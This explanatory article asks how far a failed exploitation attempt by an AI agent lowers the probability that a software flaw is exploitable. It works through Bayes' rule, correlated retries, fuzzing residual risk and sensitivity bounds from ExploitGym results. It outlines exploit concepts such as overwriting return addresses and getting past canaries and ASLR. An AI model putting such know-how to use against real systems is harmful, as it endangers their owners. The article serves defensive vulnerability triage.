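# Failed automated exploitation as evidence that a vulnerability is not exploitable

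## What does it mean for a vulnerability to be exploitable, and what does an automated attempt test?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that may let someone break the rules a system should enforce, such as who may read a file, change a record or run a program. An exploit is an input or program that uses such a flaw to gain something those rules forbid. Many flaws can't be used this way, because some crash a program without giving anyone access and others sit in code that no outsider can reach. A finding is a reported flaw that someone must decide whether and when to fix. Security teams want to know which findings an attacker could use, since those need repair first.

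Building an exploit to find out whether a vulnerability is exploitable has long been work for specialists. AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps using software tools, now do part of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, notes that such attempts help defenders judge how severe a flaw is and what to patch first. A successful attempt shows that the vulnerability is exploitable, but a team may also take a failed attempt as evidence that it is not, and postpone the repair. The strength of that evidence depends on what "exploitable" means and what the agent did.

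### From a flaw to an attack

A program might have a function that copies a user's text into a buffer, a reserved strip of memory, without checking the text's length. If the buffer is 12 bytes long, it holds eleven characters and the byte that marks the end of the text. A longer text runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites other values that the program needs, including the return address, the location where the processor continues once the function ends.

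A user who types a long row of the letter A will probably see the program crash, because the processor tries to continue at an address made of As. This triggering input shows that the flaw is real but gains the user nothing. An attacker who works out which characters overwrite the return address can choose where the processor goes next. This partial control is a building block that exploit writers call a primitive. If the attacker can also place instructions in memory, or string together pieces of code that the program already contains, they can make the processor do what they want, which is called code execution. If the program runs with administrator rights, the attacker then has those rights too.

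Modern systems use mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A stack canary is a random value placed in front of the return address; the program checks it before the function returns and stops if an overflow has changed it. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker cannot tell which address to write. An attacker with a second flaw that reveals memory contents may get past both.

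A crash is therefore still far from a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a benchmark called ExploitBench that divides the progression from one to the other into 16 capabilities on five tiers. It tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. An agent may gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, which encloses a web page's objects, but never break out of it. A tool that returns only "success" or "failure" does not distinguish an attempt that stopped one step short from one that never got beyond the crash.

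### Exploitable by whom, where and to what end

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a more exact definition by comparing a program with the machine its developer meant to build. A flaw lets an attacker push the program into a state that the intended machine does not have. Code meant for valid states then operates on invalid ones, and every further input works as an instruction to an accidental computer, the "weird machine" of the title. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended one. Dullien's example is a small server that stores secrets under passwords and should give nobody better odds of obtaining a secret than guessing. Someone who corrupts the server's memory and still has to guess has found a bug but does not have an exploit.

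Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the attacker. Dullien considers an attacker whose only unusual power is to flip a single bit of the server's memory at any moment, and shows that this attacker can exploit one version of the server but provably can't exploit another with simpler data structures. A stronger attacker might be able to exploit both. Real attackers differ in skill, time and access. In *ULYSSES*, a paper on an automated exploiter for web applications, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) study a flaw in an application called rConfig that lets a logged-in user download files from outside the intended folder. This flaw is useless to an outsider without an account but could be valuable to a disgruntled employee who has one.

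Exploitability depends just as much on configuration. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in the V8 engine whose triggering input crashed a debugging version but produced only a harmless error message on the ordinary release version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still used the flaw to execute code on the release version with ASLR and the sandboxes switched off, but could not do so once they were switched back on.

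Definitions of exploitability also differ in what an attacker must achieve. ExploitGym counts only code execution. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that searches for vulnerabilities and tests them, calls a flaw exploitable if an attacker can use it to do something on a running system, or on a user's machine, that they couldn't do before. Its examples include reading and writing files, bypassing a login and taking down a service. A flaw that only lets a stranger crash a server is therefore exploitable under this definition, but every attempt to exploit it in ExploitGym would fail.

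### Four meanings of "not exploitable"

People who call a finding "not exploitable" may mean that no exploit can exist, whatever input an attacker of the stated kind sends, including inputs nobody has thought of. Dullien explains that this claim is so hard to support for a large program because the attacker is programming a computer that nobody designed, whose instructions the attacker can learn only by experiment. The argument has to cover every way the program could enter an invalid state and everything that might happen afterward.

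They may mean, more modestly, that no exploit works in their own environment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA hosts a standard vocabulary for this. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists five reasons for declaring a product "not affected" by a known vulnerability:

- The product does not contain the component.
- The component does not contain the vulnerable code.
- The product never executes that code.
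- An attacker cannot control the code.
- Built-in protections block the attack.

Heartbleed, for instance, did not affect applications that used the encryption library OpenSSL only to generate random numbers, because the flaw was in a different part of the library. Such claims rest on facts about a product that others can check, and they lapse when those facts change. The guidance also limits these claims to known ways of attack, leaving out chains that involve future or unknown vulnerabilities.

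A third meaning is that no exploit is publicly known, which can change quickly. Oke and colleagues sampled the public vulnerability notices in GitHub's advisory database and estimate that about half came without a demonstrated exploit. They tried their own tool on 25 vulnerabilities, and it built working exploits for four that previously had none.

Finally, the phrase may mean only that a particular tool found no exploit. This describes the result of one run, and it can be true whether or not the software is exploitable. A tool will find no exploit if none can exist, but it can also miss one that criminals are already using and its makers have never seen. The two cases are easy to confuse because tools label the result of a run as if it were a property of the software. ULYSSES, for example, ends an attempt by sorting each line of attack into "exploitable", "vulnerable but non-exploitable"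 or "benign".

### Two kinds of proof

Shakevsky and colleagues distinguish two things a tool can demonstrate. A proof of vulnerability is an executable test that shows a security property being violated in isolation. An automatic check, which they call a bug oracle, decides whether the violation occurred. The most common bug oracles are memory sanitizers, which are additions to a program that make it crash when it accesses memory illegally. The long row of As would pass such a test. A proof of exploitability is an end-to-end test that demonstrates an attacker's capability against a deployed system in a realistic environment, and it may require chaining several vulnerabilities.

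A flaw that is proven to be a vulnerability can still be unexploitable. The isolated test may run with privileges that no attacker has, a mitigation may block the attack, or the flaw may give an attacker too little, such as a read of one extra byte. In a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects, Antiproof flagged 17,574 candidates and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. About 700 flaws therefore had only a proof of vulnerability. The totals don't show how many of these no attacker could use and how many were exploitable but the system failed to build an exploit.

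Defenders also automate the work because of numbers of this size. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to review only 100 of their findings by hand. Oke and colleagues report that GitHub's database published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, its highest monthly figure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, closed their reward programme for bug reports after a flood of poor AI-written submissions. Teams that cannot fix everything at once can already use public aids to rank vulnerabilities. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a vulnerability's main characteristics into a numerical severity score. According to the training institute SANS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within 30 days. Lists of known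 exploited vulnerabilities, of which CISA's is the best known, record flaws that attackers have already used. None of these aids involves attacking a copy of the team's own system, which an automated attempt can do.

### How an automated attempt runs

An automated exploiter is a tool or AI agent that tries to build a working exploit for a finding. In ExploitGym, the agent receives the program's source code and build scripts, the compiled program with its launch settings, a description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability. By default, the benchmark withholds the patch, which would reveal the cause. The agent works in an isolated environment and communicates with a remote target that runs the vulnerable program. It reads code, sends the target a candidate input, inspects the response and revises the input. It can also reset the target to a clean state. In the main experiments, each agent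 gets one two-hour attempt per flaw.

ULYSSES can start from less, such as the output of a code scanner or an advisory alone. A planning agent drafts several attacks, other agents try them in parallel against the live application, and a reflection agent summarizes the results for the next round. An attack that failed in one round may work once a later round finds a different entry point. The loop stops at a time limit or a maximum number of rounds, so some ideas may remain untried.

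An automated exploiter should not judge its own success, because many of the exploits it reports may not be real. When Oke and colleagues tested this on a set of artificial flaws, only 42 per cent of the exploits that their full system reported were real, and only 19 per cent of those from a simpler agent. Such tools therefore use a separate program to check for an effect. In ExploitGym, the target holds a flag, a freshly generated secret that no permitted route reaches, and the agent has to submit it. Antiproof sets a different challenge for each capability. To test for unauthorised file reading, its oracle puts a random secret in a protected file and accepts the proof only if the exploit returns the secret. To test for code execution, it prepares a script that would write the secret to a certain place, then checks whether the secret is there.

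A captured flag does not show which flaw the agent used. Real programs often have several, and 90 of the 210 flags that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured in ExploitGym came from exploiting a vulnerability other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues therefore have a second AI agent read the record of each successful run and decide whether the exploit used the intended flaw. They tested two such judges on 58 runs that human experts had labelled; one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. If the agent takes over the machine through a different flaw, the run counts as a failure, which is the right result for the vulnerability being tested even though the machine can still be attacked.

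### Why success and failure weigh differently

After a success the team holds a working exploit that others can run again. After a failure it holds a log. The difference in what the two establish comes out in the notation of Shakevsky and colleagues. Let *E* be the test environment, *C* a capability such as reading a protected file, and *π* a candidate proof, meaning a program that tries to demonstrate *C*. The oracle for *C* computes

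*O*<sub>C</sub>(*E*, *π*) = 1 if *π* demonstrates *C* against *E*, and 0 otherwise.

A finding is exploitable in *E*, for the goal *C*, if at least one program *π* that uses the flaw and lies within the attacker's means gives 1. It is not exploitable if every such program gives 0. One success proves that the finding is exploitable, but an agent that tries two hundred programs and gets 0 each time has not proved that it isn't, because it has checked only some of the programs the attacker could write. As Shakevsky and colleagues put it, a rejected proof does not imply the absence of the capability.

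A successful exploit is evidence only about the environment in which it was tested. For example, an exploit that works with ASLR off may not work with ASLR on. The result also depends on how accurately the oracle models the real system. Within those limits, later failed attempts do not invalidate the result.

A failed attempt does not by itself show whether a vulnerability is exploitable. An attempt can fail because nobody could exploit the flaw, because the agent ran out of time, or because the model refused the task on safety grounds. Wang and colleagues list all three as possible causes of failure in their own benchmark, and they often cannot tell which one applies because they do not have a known exploit for every task. A failure begins to count as evidence once we know the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of exploitable vulnerabilities it exploits with a given budget and setting.

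ULYSSES built a working exploit for the rConfig flaw when Oke and colleagues gave it either the public advisory or a code scanner's findings. With neither, it eventually located the vulnerable code. But the application also contains a protective component that guards other downloads and not the vulnerable one. This component misled the planning agent, and the run ended without an exploit.

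## How much should a failed attempt change the probability that a bug is exploitable?

Suppose a team thinks a finding has a 30 per cent chance of being exploitable, and an automated exploiter then tries and fails to exploit it. The team can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how far the 30 per cent should fall. The formula requires the probability before the test, called the prior (*p*), and the tool's sensitivity (*s*), which here means the chance that the run would have succeeded if the finding is exploitable.

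### A single failure

The calculation is easiest with whole findings. Take 1,000 findings like this one, of which 300 are exploitable, and a tool with a sensitivity of 50 per cent. The tool exploits 150 of the 300 and fails on the other 150. It also fails on all 700 findings that nobody can exploit, as long as its oracle never accepts a false exploit. That makes 850 failures, and 150 of them, or 17.6 per cent, concern exploitable findings. In symbols,

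*P*(exploitable | failure) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A failure multiplies the odds of exploitability by 1 − *s*, so a failure at 50 per cent sensitivity halves them. If the probability was 30 per cent, the odds fall from 3 to 7 to 1.5 to 7. The table gives the probability of exploitability after one failure for three priors.

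| Sensitivity | Prior 5% | Prior 30% | Prior 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| 97.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.3% |

If a tool can exploit only 6 per cent of exploitable bugs, its failure on a bug barely changes the probability that the bug is exploitable. For one failed run to lower that probability from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the tool would have to be able to exploit almost 98 per cent of exploitable bugs.

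False successes weaken the evidence from a failed attempt a little, because they make the tool fail less often on findings that nobody can exploit. If the oracle wrongly accepts an exploit for one in ten of those findings, the probability that a finding is exploitable after a failed attempt rises from 17.6 to 19.2 per cent.

The sensitivity, *s*, must also be that of the actual run. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. Such a run would fail whether or not the bug was exploitable, so *s* is zero and the probability that the bug is exploitable stays at 30 per cent.

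### When absence of evidence counts

A failed attempt is evidence against exploitability whenever the tool had some chance of success. The common objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. In the example with 50 per cent sensitivity, the team sees a 15 per cent chance of success, which would raise its estimate to 100 per cent. The estimates after success and failure, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average the original 30 per cent, so a failure must lower the estimate to 17.6 per cent.

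The philosopher Elliott Sober charitably interprets the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is typically weak evidence of absence. This is true of insensitive tests. A fishing net with a ten-centimetre mesh comes up without small fish whether or not the lake holds any. A failed attempt is strong evidence against exploitability only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had an exploit existed.

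Statisticians who avoid priors reach the same condition. In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, Mayo and Cox (2006) point out that data can fit a hypothesis and its rivals equally well. A negative result supports the claim that a flaw is absent if the test had a high probability of revealing the flaw had it been there. They cite Jerzy Neyman, a founder of statistical testing, who thought it "dangerous" to treat a negative result as confirmation when the test had little chance of detecting an important discrepancy.

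At 6 per cent sensitivity, a failed attempt lowers the estimate by about a percentage point under Bayes' rule, but under Mayo and Cox's principle it does not support "not exploitable" at all. At 90 per cent sensitivity, the failure meets their condition for supporting "not exploitable" whatever the prior, yet a finding that started with a 70 per cent probability of being exploitable still has a probability of almost one in five. A team deciding which findings can wait needs that probability, and calculating it requires a prior.

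Mayo and Cox also limit the inference to a particular discrepancy that the test could detect. For example, a tool might exploit nearly every simple stack overflow but rarely chain two flaws successfully. If it fails on a bug, that is good evidence that no simple exploit exists, but poor evidence that the bug can't be exploited in combination with another flaw.

### The right sensitivity and the right prior

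Averages over a whole benchmark can mislead for the same reason. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 520 flaws in ordinary programs and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It exploited 107 of the flaws in ordinary programs, about 21 per cent, but only 12 of those in the kernel, or 6 per cent. GPT-5.5 exploited fewer flaws overall but more in the kernel, with 22. Even the ranking of two tools can therefore depend on the kind of flaw. These shares are not exact sensitivities, because some of the flaws may be unexploitable.

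Applying a tool's average sensitivity to a hard finding can cause a large error. If four-fifths of the exploitable flaws in a benchmark are easy, and the tool exploits 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, its average sensitivity is 74 per cent. A team that starts with a 30 per cent probability that a hard finding is exploitable, and uses this average, will lower its estimate to 10 per cent after a failed attempt. The correct figure, using the 10 per cent sensitivity for hard flaws, is 27.8 per cent.

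Mitigations can affect both *p* and *s*. With mitigations off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the benchmark's flaws. When Wang and colleagues reran those tasks with standard mitigations on, 45 exploits still succeeded. In the other cases, the mitigations may have stopped every possible exploit, which lowers *p*, or only the ones the model could produce, which lowers *s*. A team that tests with mitigations on should use a sensitivity measured with mitigations on.

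The prior depends on who or what found the bug. Some bugs are found by fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and record the crashes, and others by people looking for flaws worth reporting. In the V8 part of the benchmark, agents exploited a larger share of the human-reported flaws than of those from ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system. Wang and colleagues suggest that human reports more often describe a flaw with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are shallow. This is plausible, but a success rate is the product of *p* and *s*, so the human-reported flaws might also have been easier to exploit.

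The probability also depends on how far someone has already checked the finding. In the Antiproof scan by Shakevsky and colleagues, 2.9 per cent of all candidates ended with a proof of exploitability, against 42 per cent of those that had a proof of vulnerability. Both figures are minimums, since the system may have missed exploits. With these figures as priors, a failure by another tool with 90 per cent sensitivity lowers the probability of exploitability to 0.3 per cent for an unchecked candidate and 6.8 per cent for a proven vulnerability.

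### Why a second failure is worth less than the first

If a tool has a chance *s* of exploiting an exploitable bug on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *s* is 20 per cent, five tries have a combined sensitivity of 67 per cent, and five failures lower the probability that the bug is exploitable from 30 per cent to 12.3 per cent. But a tool could also average 20 per cent because it always exploits a fifth of exploitable bugs and never the rest. The first failure then lowers the probability from 30 per cent to 25.5 per cent, and the next four do not change it.

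Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe the cases in between. Each problem has its own success rate *θ*, and the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − E((1 − *θ*)<sup>*n*</sup>),

where E is the average over problems. They prove that the independent formula is only an upper bound, which the tool reaches only if every problem has the same *θ*. With more tries, the combined sensitivity climbs towards the share of problems that the tool can solve at all. If half of all exploitable flaws have a *θ* of 40 per cent and half have a *θ* of zero, the average is again 20 per cent, but five tries reach only 46 per cent and no number of tries exceeds 50.

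Progress can be very slow even if the tool has some chance of exploiting every flaw. In another of their models, many problems have a *θ* close to zero, and the share that the tool misses shrinks only as a power of *n*. With one set of values that keeps the average success rate at 20 per cent, the tool still misses 29 per cent of exploitable flaws after 100 tries, and halving that share takes about sixteen times as many tries. If every try were independent and had a 20 per cent chance of success, the tool would miss about two in ten billion. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that such slow improvement occurs exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a matching power law near zero. How much many retries help therefore depends on the flaws that the tool almost never exploits, and a small trial gives the least information about those.

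The best data on such retries come from a slightly different task. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and asked it to trigger each flaw, not to build a full exploit. All 100 were known to be exploitable because they came from kernelCTF, a Google reward programme in which researchers demonstrate working exploits. The agent triggered 56 flaws in a first run and 52 in a second, but the second run triggered only 7 of the 44 that the first had missed, or 16 per cent. Together the two runs covered 63 flaws, whereas independent runs would have covered about 79. A third run on the remaining 37 added one, and further runs added none.

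If exploitation behaved the same way, a team's 30 per cent prior would fall to 15.9 per cent after the first failure. A second failure would lower it to 8.3 per cent if the runs were independent, but only to 13.7 per cent at the rates Pu and colleagues observed. To update on a retry, the team needs the tool's sensitivity on flaws it has already missed once.

Attempts that look different can still fail for the same reason. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by four older or smaller models on one machine with several vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini used 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs, but in 82 of those runs it attacked the same service first. Qwen2.5-coder declared the attack finished too early in 52 of its 100 runs. Retries help more when the outcome depends partly on chance. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks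 on mobile apps, agents reproduced exploits of an app's server more reliably than attacks from one app on another, which depend on timing and setup.

Trying a different agent helps more than rerunning the same one, but different agents also miss some of the same vulnerabilities. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair 250 vulnerabilities, with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts on 68, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of those 68. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon missed 52, 53 and 57 tasks respectively. If their failures were independent, the three would have had only two or three missed tasks in common, but they had 24.

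Runs can also share a fault that has nothing to do with the flaw. The test machine may run a patched version of the program, for instance, or a firewall may block the exploit's traffic. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work out the effect for a test of whether a number is prime. Each round of the test catches a non-prime with a probability of at least three-quarters, so *k* rounds should miss one with a probability of at most 4<sup>−*k*</sup>. But a memory error might make the program accept every number. If this has happened with probability *p*<sub>f</sub>, the risk of a miss is

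4<sup>−*k*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>f</sub>) + *p*<sub>f</sub>,

which never falls below *p*<sub>f</sub>, however many rounds the program runs.

The same calculation applies to exploitation. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the harness is broken in a way that makes every run fail, then no number of failures can lower a 30 per cent prior probability of exploitability below 2.1 per cent. A team can reduce this risk by first running the tool, in the same environment, on a flaw known to be exploitable.

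In some of Gunn and colleagues' examples, too much agreement reduces confidence. If enough witnesses all identify the same suspect, a biased police line-up becomes the more likely explanation. Failed exploits do not lower confidence in this way, because a tool is certain to fail when no exploit exists, but further failures eventually stop adding evidence.

### What zero successes in *n* tries rule out

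A team can draw a conclusion from repeated failures without any prior, provided it is clear about what the conclusion concerns. Let *q* be the tool's chance of success per try on this particular finding. If the tries are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *q* for which this probability is still at least 5 per cent is

*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

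and statisticians use it as a 95 per cent upper bound. For one failure the bound is 95 per cent, for five it is about 45, and for thirty about 9.5. The familiar shortcut 3/*n* works well for thirty tries but gives 60 per cent for five.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption for repeated attempts at one bug than for a mixture of flaws. Bay and Yearick find that attempts at the same problem are close to independent, and that the correlation arises because some problems are harder than others. The attempts must be fresh runs with the same settings, which excludes the rounds of a tool like ULYSSES that learns from its earlier attempts.

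The bound applies to this tool's success rate on this finding, not to the probability that the finding is exploitable. Pu and colleagues' agent never triggered 36 of the kernel flaws it was tested on, but other people had written working exploits for all 36. The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker with a better model, more time or a second vulnerability.

Even an attacker with the same tool may run it more often. A tool that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will still fail thirty times in a row about 21 per cent of the time, so thirty failures don't rule out that success rate. At that rate, another fifty runs would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

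### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have for years studied a similar problem, which is how much risk remains after a long campaign finds nothing. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats a fuzzing campaign like an ecologist's survey of species, where each generated input is a sample and each path through the program is a species. He uses the campaign's record to estimate the probability that the next input will take a new path. In one example, this probability was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At that rate, a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second would still find a new path roughly every 14 hours.

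*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found. This risk is at most the probability that the next input reveals anything new, such as a new piece of code, which is at most the expected number of new pieces it reveals. The usual method, the Good-Turing estimator, approximates that expected number by dividing the number of pieces of code the campaign has reached exactly once by the number of inputs. If the campaign has reached many pieces only once, it has probably not yet reached many others.

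This estimate can be far too high because a single input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is meaningless as a limit on a probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. In a test on four programs with known crashes, their method still overstated the risk of a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, but it was far closer than the older method. Overstating the risk wastes testing time but does not create false confidence.

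The guarantee depends on the fuzzer drawing its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, which many fuzzers don't do. Greybox fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and modify them further, so the probability of hitting a given error rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that estimators that assume a fixed distribution then substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate is low enough might be ending a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

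Rare bugs are a problem even for simple fuzzers. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* considers a program with a group of common bugs and a similarly large group of much rarer ones. Discoveries level off early in the campaign as if only the common bugs existed, and there is no sign of the second group in the data until the fuzzer has run long enough. Real campaigns also miss whole groups of bugs. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a media framework for Linux desktops that had long been part of Google's continuous fuzzing service. In December 2024, a researcher who audited it discovered 29 new vulnerabilities.

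Automated exploitation fits the fuzzing assumptions even less well. A fuzzing campaign may contain billions of samples, while a team might run an exploitation agent only five times. The agent also chooses each input based on the previous ones, so its chances of success can improve during a run. In six-hour runs by Wang and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, with no clear plateau.

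Exploitation also lacks an obvious counterpart to code coverage. A fuzzer makes many minor discoveries, such as newly covered code, which a team can use to estimate the rate of rarer ones. An agent can discover new primitives on the way to an exploit, but the final step may only combine primitives it already has, so a lack of new ones doesn't limit the chance of success. Human attackers also don't draw their inputs from the agent's distribution. A team therefore can't estimate how often the tool misses exploitable bugs from a log of its failures, and has to test it on other bugs that have known exploits.

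## How often do automated exploiters miss exploits that exist?

Measuring sensitivity directly requires vulnerabilities with known exploits, and collections of these are small. ExploitGym is much larger, but it includes many flaws that may be impossible to exploit. Its results still put limits on how sensitive the agents can be, and a smaller test on web applications measures sensitivity directly.

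### How ExploitGym works

Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws, of which 520 are memory errors in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg. These come mainly from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, and cover 161 projects. Another 185 are in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The only flaws that come with a known exploit are the kernel flaws from kernelCTF, the Google reward programme that also supplied Pu and colleagues with their test cases. The other kernel flaws come from syzbot, a Google service that fuzzes the kernel and publishes the crashes.

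Wang and colleagues prepared the software so that an agent could reach the flag only through a real exploit. OSS-Fuzz builds its programs with memory sanitizers, which would stop every exploit by deliberately crashing the program, so the team rebuilt the programs without them. They left out interpreters that already let a user run system commands, and they removed the functions for reading files and running commands from V8's test shell. In the kernel tests, the agent started as a restricted process in a virtual machine and had to break out by attacking the kernel.

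In the two-hour attempts with mitigations off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The other three models each exploited 12 or fewer. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in all, but 69 of them came from unintended flaws and did not count.

For most models, two judge agents checked every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and human reviewers decided the rest. Cheng and colleagues explain that Anthropic itself ran the trials of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Those trials had only one judge. In the comparison with human experts, 28 exploits used an unrelated flaw, and that judge wrongly accepted 2 of them. At that rate, about five of Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to affect the calculations below.

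### From scores to sensitivities

Wang and colleagues do not report sensitivities, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, but their counts set limits on what the sensitivities could be.

At one extreme, all 898 flaws are exploitable, and the sensitivity of Claude Mythos Preview is 157/898, or 17.5 per cent. At the other, the only exploitable flaws are those that an agent has already exploited. Across all their experiments with mitigations off, Wang and colleagues count 239 of these. If *N* is the true number of exploitable flaws, the model's sensitivity is

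*s* = 157/*N*, with 239 ≤ *N* ≤ 898,

which puts it between 17.5 and 65.7 per cent. The table gives the successes by type of software and the same limits for each model.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Kernel | Total | Lowest possible sensitivity | Highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 17.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 13.4% | 50.2% |
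| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Even on the most favourable assumption, the best agent, Claude Mythos Preview, missed a third of the exploitable flaws, GPT-5.5 missed half and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 94 per cent. If a team starts with a 30 per cent probability that a finding is exploitable, a failure by Claude Mythos Preview lowers it to between 12.8 and 26.1 per cent. A failure by Claude Opus 4.6 leaves it at 28.7 per cent or more.

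The upper limits on sensitivity are lower for some kinds of software. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, so at least 22 are exploitable. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 12, so its sensitivity for kernel flaws is at most 55 per cent.

The counts also give a minimum number of failures that were misses, without requiring a prior. Claude Mythos Preview failed to exploit 741 flaws in its two-hour runs, and at least 82 of those (11 per cent) were exploitable. A team that closed every finding on which this agent failed would have closed those 82 too. At least 119 of GPT-5.5's 778 failures were misses, as were at least 224 of Claude Opus 4.6's 883.

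Other agents exploited 33 of the 82 flaws within two hours. The remaining 49 were exploited in runs where Wang and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, so Claude Mythos Preview must have exploited nearly all of the 49 after failing to do so in two hours. Because of the cost, no other model was given six hours. GPT-5.5 might also have benefited from more time, since 36 per cent of its runs were still going when the two hours ended.

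### Estimating the exploits that nobody found

The upper limits assume that every exploitable flaw is among the 239, which is unlikely. Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, called capture-recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, and the lake holds about 500. With catches of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, of which *m* animals appear in both, the estimate is

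*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*.

It seems natural to treat the two agents' results as the two samples in a capture-recapture estimate, although Wang and colleagues do not do so. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and both exploited 91 of the same flaws. This gives an estimate of 157 × 120/91, or about 207 exploitable flaws. Claude Mythos Preview would then have exploited 76 per cent of the exploitable flaws, and GPT-5.5 58 per cent.

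But agents have already exploited 239 of the flaws, so 207 is too low. The estimate is too low even as a forecast of what longer runs would find. All the agents together exploited 190 flaws in two hours, so an estimate of 207 implies that only 17 were left to find, but the six-hour runs added 49.

Capture-recapture assumes that a flaw exploited by one agent is no more likely than any other to be exploited by a second. But agents tend to succeed on the same easy flaws and fail on the same hard ones, so their successes overlap more than they would by chance. A larger overlap lowers the estimate of how many exploitable flaws remain, so the estimate comes out too low.

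In an invented benchmark of 400 exploitable flaws, 160 are easy and 240 are hard. Two agents each have a 75 per cent chance of exploiting an easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of exploiting a hard one. On average, each agent exploits 132 flaws, about 91 of which the other also exploits. Capture-recapture then estimates the total as 132 × 132/91, or about 190 flaws, which is less than half the true number. This estimate implies that each agent has a sensitivity of 69 per cent, but the true figure is 33 per cent.

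The total number of exploitable flaws is unknown, but the larger it is, the more strongly the two real agents share blind spots. If only 239 flaws are exploitable, independent agents with the same scores would have about 79 successes in common, not far below the actual 91. If 500 are exploitable, they would have only 38 in common.

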